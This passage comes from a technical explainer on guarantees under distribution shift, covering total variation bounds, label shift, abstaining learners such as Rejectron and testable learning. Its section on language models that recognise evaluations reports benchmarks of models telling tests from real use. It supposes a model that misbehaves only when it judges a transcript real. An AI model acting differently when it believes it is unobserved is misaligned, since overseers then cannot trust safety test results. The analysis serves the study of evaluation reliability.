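A balanced accuracy of a = 95% therefore proves a distance of at least 2a − 1 = 0.9. We have to measure the accuracy on inputs that the classifier wasn't trained on. With 1,000 such inputs from each distribution, sampling error could inflate 2a − 1 by about 0.07, so a measured accuracy of 95% shows with 99% confidence that the distance is at least 0.83.

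A distance of 0.9 also rules out small values of the multiplicative measures. A cap of B on the density ratio implies TV ≤ 1 − 1/B, so B must be at least 10. The second moment must be at least 10 too, because the chi-squared divergence is at least

[Q(A) − P(A)]² / [P(A)·(1 − P(A))],

and P(A) is at most 0.1 when Q(A) − P(A) is 0.9. Importance weighting would then make 10,000 training examples worth at most about 1,000.

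However, a predictor can remain accurate even when the distance is large. In the red-pixel example, a classifier that uses only the corner pixel separates the two sets of photos perfectly, but a predictor that ignores the pixel loses no accuracy.

If a classifier fails to tell the two samples apart, the distance may still be large, since a different classifier might succeed. In the earlier example with a trillion inputs, the distance was 1/2, but no classifier could detect it from a realistic sample. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023) point out in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* that even in simple cases, the number of samples needed to test whether two distributions are close grows exponentially with the dimension. A useful upper bound requires more structure. For example, if we knew that both distributions were normal with the same known covariance, we would only have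 to estimate their means. It also helps to consider only the events on which hypotheses disagree, as in estimates of the discrepancy.

### Language models that recognize evaluations

Developers estimate how often a language model misbehaves by running it on test prompts. If P is the distribution of tests and Q the distribution of real use, the total variation bound implies that the rate of misbehaviour in use is at most the rate in tests plus TV(P, Q). But language models can often distinguish tests from real use, which gives a lower bound on TV(P, Q).

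*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell evaluations from real use. Each model read 413 transcripts of evaluations and 333 of real use, and answered up to five questions about each, such as whether it came from a benchmark. A transcript's score is the share of answers in which the model called it an evaluation. The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a random evaluation transcript scores higher than a random transcript of real use, counting ties as half.

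We can convert an AUC into a bound on total variation. For each threshold on the score, let y be the share of evaluation transcripts above it and x the share of real-use transcripts above it. The AUC is the area under the curve of y against x. At every threshold y − x is at most TV, so the curve lies below the line y = x + TV. The area above the curve must therefore include a triangle of area (1 − TV)²/2, which gives

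TV ≥ 1 − √(2·(1 − AUC)).

The table applies this formula to the AUCs in *EvalDetectBench* and to those Li and colleagues quote from an earlier benchmark by Needham and colleagues (2025), which had 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The distances in the last column come from the formula and are not in either set of results. They ignore sampling error.

| Benchmark and model | AUC | Total variation is at least |
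|---|---|---|
| Needham and colleagues, best of nine models | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| The same, for tasks in which the model acts as an agent | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| *EvalDetectBench*, weakest of 12 models | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| *EvalDetectBench*, GPT-5.4 | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| *EvalDetectBench*, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.87 | 0.49 |
| *EvalDetectBench*, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.89 | 0.53 |

If a model misbehaves in 1% of tests and the distance is 0.53, the total variation bound can't guarantee a rate below 54% in real use. This distance is harder to dismiss than the one in the red-pixel example because the classifier is the model itself. If Claude Opus 4.6 misbehaved only on transcripts that scored below the best threshold, its misbehavior rate would be at least 53 percentage points higher in real use than in tests.

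Li and colleagues did not study whether models act on this ability. They asked the models directly, so they regard their results as an upper limit on what a model would notice without being asked. They also assumed, without testing it, that the models answered honestly.

These distances apply only to the transcripts that were compared, and the real-use transcripts come from public sources, which probably don't match any company's traffic. When six models judged one another's real-use transcripts, which model had written a transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in scores. Every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts the most like real use. The effect remained when the judge rewrote up to the last nine messages of a conversation. Some of the measured distance may therefore reflect which models wrote the transcripts. A developer's own tests could be closer to its traffic or further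 from it.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looked for the same information inside six models. In every model, a linear classifier applied to the activations at the best layer could separate tests from real use with an AUC above 0.7. Activations depend on the input, so the total variation distance between test and real-use activations can't exceed the distance between the inputs. An AUC of 0.7 implies a distance of at least 0.23, though picking the best of many layers may inflate the AUC somewhat.

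### Natural shifts in tabular data

Several benchmarks collect shifts that occurred naturally. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) presents 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks from areas such as finance, education and health care, each with its own shift between training and deployment. According to the paper, researchers had paid little attention to shifts in tabular data, even though such data are common in credit scoring and medical diagnosis.

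Guarantees that assume covariate shift require that only the inputs change, while the labelling rule stays fixed. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied natural shifts in five tabular data sets with 86,000 model configurations and found that changes in the labelling rule were the most common kind of shift. They argue that earlier benchmarks implicitly focused on covariate shift, and that conclusions about which algorithms work well may not hold when the labelling rule changes.

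A retitled version of the paper, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, compares 60,000 configurations, including distributionally robust methods. Hyperparameters, such as the settings of the underlying model, affected performance more than the type of ball or its radius, which is the quantity in the guarantee.

Five data sets can't establish how common each kind of shift is in general. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) describes changes in the inputs as the main kind of shift in vision and language, but says that when the labelling rule changes in tabular tasks, the training data may provide little information about deployment. Its experiments cover 7,650 shifts between places, using three prediction tasks from census data.

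The bounds can also be far from the measured errors. In the census experiment, the agnostic bound of Aaronson and colleagues was about three times the error in Texas. Aaronson and colleagues also say, as a judgement rather than a measurement, that the discrepancy condition, under which no hypothesis can distinguish training from deployment, seems almost never to hold in cases of practical interest.

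The same experiment shows why a bound based on a single distance can be loose for some predictors. The model with 702 columns lost 10.3 points of balanced accuracy between California and Texas. Ignoring sampling error, the total variation distance between Californians and Texans with the same label, averaged over the two labels, is therefore at least 0.103. Any valid cap on this distance would have to allow for a loss of at least 10.3 points. The model with 102 columns lost only 0.7 points, so the bound would be at least about 15 times its actual loss.

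### When the labelling rule changes

The factor-B argument and importance weighting both require the expected loss ℓ(x) at each input x to be the same in training and deployment. If the labelling rule changes, this requirement fails, and so does every guarantee that depends on it. For example, if the input distribution stays the same but every label is reversed, the density ratio is 1 everywhere, yet a rule that makes no errors in training is wrong on every deployment input.

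To repair the argument, we have to limit the change in the labels as well. Let l_P(x) and l_Q(x) be the probabilities that input x has label 1 in training and in deployment. A rule that answers 0 at x has expected loss l(x), and a rule that answers 1 has expected loss 1 − l(x). Either way, the loss changes by at most |l_Q(x) − l_P(x)|, so

R_Q(h) ≤ B·R_P(h) + Δ, where Δ = E_Q|l_Q(x) − l_P(x)|.

For the photo classifier with B = 5 and a training error of 1%, the bound rises from 5% to 15% if Δ = 0.1. More training data can't reduce Δ. A learner that weights its examples by the exact density ratio approaches the best rule for the new inputs with the old labels. Its deployment risk can be up to 2Δ above the lowest in the class, or 20 percentage points here.

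The labelling rule can appear to change because the data leave out a variable. Suppose workers with a certain census record have an 80% chance of earning over $50,000 in high-wage areas and a 40% chance in low-wage areas, but the record doesn't include the area. If 75% of these workers live in high-wage areas in the training data and 25% in the deployment data, the probability that a worker with this record earns over $50,000 falls from 70% to 50%. If we add the area to the record, the labelling rule stays the same and only the inputs change.

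However, this repair raises the density ratio to 3, because low-wage areas are three times as common among these workers in deployment as in training. Each added variable makes a fixed labelling rule more plausible, but it may also raise the cap on the density ratio and can never lower it. The example with 400 coordinates showed that many small shifts together can make the ratio enormous.

*A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) provides formal tests of whether the inputs, the labels or the relationship between them has changed. These tests can help a user decide what to fix, but a negative result doesn't prove that Δ is small. Detecting a change in the labelling rule requires some labelled deployment data.

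With labelled deployment data, we can measure the deployment error of a fixed predictor. If we measure it on a thousand randomly chosen deployment examples, we can say with 99% confidence that the true error is at most about 5 percentage points higher than the measured error, without assuming anything about the shift. We need a cap on Δ mainly when we have no deployment labels, and without them we cannot check the cap.

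Some earlier guarantees allow the labels to change. The total variation and Wasserstein distances can compare labelled examples instead of inputs, and the discrepancy bound includes the joint error λ. But each guarantee then requires a limit on the same unknown change in labels. For instance, if the inputs stay the same, the training and deployment errors of any rule add up to at least |l_Q(x) − l_P(x)| at each input, so λ is at least Δ.

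### Learners that may abstain

If the labelling rule is fixed, a learner can avoid assuming a limit on the shift by sometimes refusing to answer. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) proves a guarantee for such learners that holds for every P and Q. The learner receives n labelled training examples and n unlabelled deployment inputs, and outputs a rule h and a set S of inputs it will answer. The true rule must belong to a class H with VC dimension d.

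Suppose the true rule gives label 1 to the points in some interval on a line. The training points with label 1 range from 2 to 5, and the nearest points with label 0 are at 1.8 and 5.3. All intervals that fit the data agree everywhere except between 1.8 and 2 and between 5 and 5.3. A learner that abstains only in those two gaps makes no errors on any deployment distribution.

If all the training points have label 0, the true interval could lie in any gap between them. Abstaining in every gap would avoid all errors, but the learner would then answer almost nothing. It can instead use the unlabelled deployment inputs, abstaining only in gaps that contain more than 1% of them and answering 0 everywhere else. The true interval fits inside one gap, so the learner is wrong on at most 1% of the deployment sample.

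Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, extends this idea to any class H. It fits a rule h from H to the training data, then searches H for another rule that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of all deployment inputs, not counting inputs where the algorithm already abstains. If it finds one, it abstains wherever the two rules disagree and searches again. Each round removes more than a share ε of all deployment inputs, so there are at most 1/ε rounds.

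When the search fails, h must be nearly correct on the deployment inputs that remain. The true rule agrees with h on all the training data, so if h were wrong on more than a share ε of the remaining inputs, the search would have found the true rule. Rejectron also never rejects a training example. A VC argument then shows that it will probably reject few new inputs from P. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner answers wrongly on at most a share 2ε of deployment inputs and abstains on at most a share ε of inputs from P, where

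ε = √(8d·ln(2n)/n) + 8·ln(16/δ)/n.

For rectangles (d = 4) and 99% confidence, about 165,000 labelled training examples and as many unlabelled deployment inputs give ε = 0.05. In general, the error shrinks as √(d/n), compared with d/n for ordinary learning in the realizable case, so halving it requires about four times as much data instead of twice as much. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no learner can improve on this rate for all classes, except by logarithmic factors.

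### How often the learner abstains

The guarantee limits abstention under P because no such limit is possible under Q. If every deployment input is of an unfamiliar kind, the learner may have to abstain on all of them. In the red-pixel example, if H contains both "animal" and "animal XOR pixel colour", Rejectron abstains on every deployment photo.

The measures of shift therefore return as limits on how often the learner abstains:

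abstention under Q ≤ abstention under P + TV(P, Q).

*Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021) uses this inequality to explain why a limit on abstention under P is still useful. If the density ratio is at most B, abstention under Q is also at most B times abstention under P. For the day and night photos, with 5% abstention in training, the two bounds are 45% and 25%. A user whose guess for B or the distance was too low would expect too many answers, but the guarantee on errors would still hold.

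Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simplified version of their approach on handwritten letters. They trained on 56,000 examples of eight lower-case letters. In one experiment, half of the deployment letters were upper-case. In another, half were near-copies of letters that the original classifier had misclassified, with one pixel slightly altered. The learner trained a second classifier to tell training letters from deployment letters, and abstained on those that looked too much like deployment letters. With a suitable threshold for abstaining, it had a low error rate on the letters it classified and rejected few ordinary ones.

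They also tried SelectiveNet, an existing abstaining classifier that doesn't use unlabelled deployment data. It handled the upper-case letters well, rejecting 21% of ordinary letters and 46% of the mixed set. The inequality for total variation allows it to reject up to 71% of the mixed set, because half of that set was ordinary. But SelectiveNet did badly on the repeated errors. An adversary who finds one accepted mistake can fill the deployment set with copies of it, and only a learner that uses the deployment set can detect the cluster.

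A learner can also abstain more often for some groups of people than for others. Goldwasser and colleagues advise against the method for tasks such as classifying faces when the training photos are mostly of light-skinned people, because the learner might abstain mainly on dark-skinned faces. They recommend collecting more diverse data or not using machine learning at all.

The achievable guarantee is weaker if no rule in the class is perfect. Goldwasser and colleagues show that when some rule has an error of at most 2% in both training and deployment, no learner can guarantee that its deployment error and its abstention under P are both below √(0.02/8) = 5%.

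Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, give a more detailed trade-off. Split λ into the training error λ_P and the deployment error λ_Q of the rule that achieves it, and let opt be the lowest training error in the class. A learner that abstains on at most a share η of inputs from P can keep its deployment error below

λ_Q + (λ_P + opt)/η + ε.

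With λ_P, λ_Q and opt all equal to 1%, the bound is 21% plus ε for η = 0.1, and 5% plus ε for η = 0.5. The factor 1/η plays the same role as the cap B. The density ratio averages 1 under P, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds 1/η on at most a fraction η of inputs drawn from P. A learner that knew the ratio could abstain on those inputs and apply the factor-B argument to the rest, with B = 1/η.

*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) builds on Rejectron to detect shifts that would harm a predictor. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) extends abstention to imitation learning, where a learner copies an expert's actions. In its setting, the environment may respond differently in deployment.

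### Testing the deployment inputs first

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan define testable learning with distribution shift, in which the learner can accept or refuse the whole deployment set. If the learner accepts, its rule must have a deployment error of at most ε with high probability. The learner must also accept with high probability if the inputs have the same distribution in training and deployment. The definition makes no assumption about the deployment distribution Q.

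In the interval example, such a learner could measure the share of deployment inputs that fall in the two gaps where the intervals that fit the data disagree, and accept if that share is small enough. It can accept even when P and Q have no inputs in common, since the other deployment inputs may lie anywhere outside the gaps. For half-spaces whose boundary passes through the origin, Klivans and colleagues prove that a similar method is efficient when the training inputs are normally distributed.

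For more complicated classes, the learner compares moments, which are averages of products of the features. It estimates every moment up to some degree k from the deployment inputs and refuses if any differs noticeably from its value under P. Otherwise, it fits a degree-k polynomial to the training labels and predicts with the polynomial's sign.

The proof requires two polynomials of degree k, one never above the true rule and one never below it, with a small average squared difference under P. The squared difference between two polynomials is itself a polynomial, so its average depends only on moments. If the training and deployment moments match, polynomials that are close in training are also close in deployment, including the two that enclose the true rule.

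The number of moments grows quickly, reaching about 4.6 million with 100 features and degree 4. The test can also reject harmless shifts, because the definition guarantees acceptance only when there is no shift. For example, a moment test with a tolerance below 0.2 would reject the earlier Gaussian shift in one coordinate, although that shift can raise a training error of 1% to at most 1.7%. Chandrasekaran and colleagues give a more tolerant learner, which must also accept when P and Q are close in total variation.

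### Running times and assumptions about P

In general, both kinds of learner need so much computation that most recent work assumes a particular form for P. Rejectron, for example, must find the rule in H with the fewest errors on a given data set, which is intractable even for some simple classes. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gave efficient abstaining learners for a fixed, known P, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues improved several of their running times.

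The table's examples of learners that accept or refuse the whole set come from Klivans and colleagues, and those of learners that abstain on single inputs come from Chandrasekaran and colleagues. The number of features is d. A DNF formula is true if every condition in at least one of its lists holds. The times for the abstaining learners are for a fixed error and abstention rate.

| Learner | Class of rules | Training inputs P | Running time |
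|---|---|---|---|
| Whole set | Half-spaces through the origin | Normal, or another standardized log-concave distribution | Polynomial in d/ε |
| Whole set | All half-spaces, realizable | Standard normal | d^(O(log(1/ε))) |
| Whole set | All half-spaces, agnostic | Standard normal, or uniform over ±1 features | About d^(O(1/ε²)) |
| Whole set | Decision trees of size s | Uniform over ±1 features | d^(O(log(s/ε))) |
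| Single inputs | Thresholds on quadratic polynomials | Uniform over ±1 features | Polynomial in d |
| Single inputs | DNF formulas of size s | Uniform over ±1 features | d^(O(log² s)), previously about d^(√s) |

For half-spaces with ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants, the exponent is about 2 in the realizable case and 100 in the agnostic case. With 100 features, the agnostic case requires far more computation than any computer can do. For some other classes, such as convex sets, Klivans and colleagues prove that the running time must grow exponentially with d, although ordinary learning is much faster.

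The assumptions about P are also strong. Census records and photographs are not normally distributed, and their features are not independent coin tosses. A user can at least examine P before deployment, and Klivans and colleagues note that the algorithm can include a test for the required form. But most real data would probably fail that test.

Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, show that efficient learning requires some assumption about P, unless a long-standing open problem turns out to be easy. They prove that, without such an assumption, an efficient learner that accepts or refuses whole sets could be turned into one that abstains on single inputs. When the original learner refuses, it has distinguished P from Q using a sample of some size m, so some classifier can tell single inputs apart with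 an advantage over chance of order 1/m. They combine many such classifiers to divide the inputs into regions where the original learner accepts, regions whose inputs come almost entirely from deployment, and regions whose inputs come almost entirely from training. The new learner abstains only in the deployment regions.

Earlier work showed that abstaining on single inputs is hard even for half-spaces, because an efficient method would also efficiently learn DNF formulas from random examples, which nobody knows how to do. The equivalence extends this difficulty to learners that reject whole sets. However, Klivans, Patel and colleagues also show that an efficient learner exists for half-spaces under every P and Q if, before seeing the deployment set, it can query the labels of training inputs it chooses.

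### Changes that unlabelled data cannot reveal

In the agnostic case, the error that a learner certifies must include a term of order λ, as Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan prove. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, reduces the other terms. His method uses the shift multiaccuracy error of a learned rule h, which is the largest value of

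Q(h ≠ f) − R_P(f)

over all rules f in H. A learner can estimate it from labelled training examples and unlabelled deployment inputs. If f\* is the rule that achieves λ, then

R_Q(h) ≤ Q(h ≠ f\*) + R_Q(f\*) ≤ (shift multiaccuracy error) + R_P(f\*) + R_Q(f\*),

and the last two terms add up to λ. Stavropoulos shows that a learner can make the shift multiaccuracy error nearly as small as a discrepancy between h and the rules in H. The resulting bound is λ plus that discrepancy, without the separate term for training error in the older bound. If one rule has the lowest error in both training and deployment, 10% in each, the bound falls from 30% to 20% plus the discrepancy. But λ remains.

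Testing the deployment inputs doesn't help with this term. If the inputs keep the same distribution and only the labelling rule changes, the definition requires the learner to accept. Suppose the learner's rule then has a deployment error of 16% instead of 1%. No unlabelled sample would show the difference, but on a hundred labelled deployment examples the learner's rule would make about 16 mistakes instead of 1.
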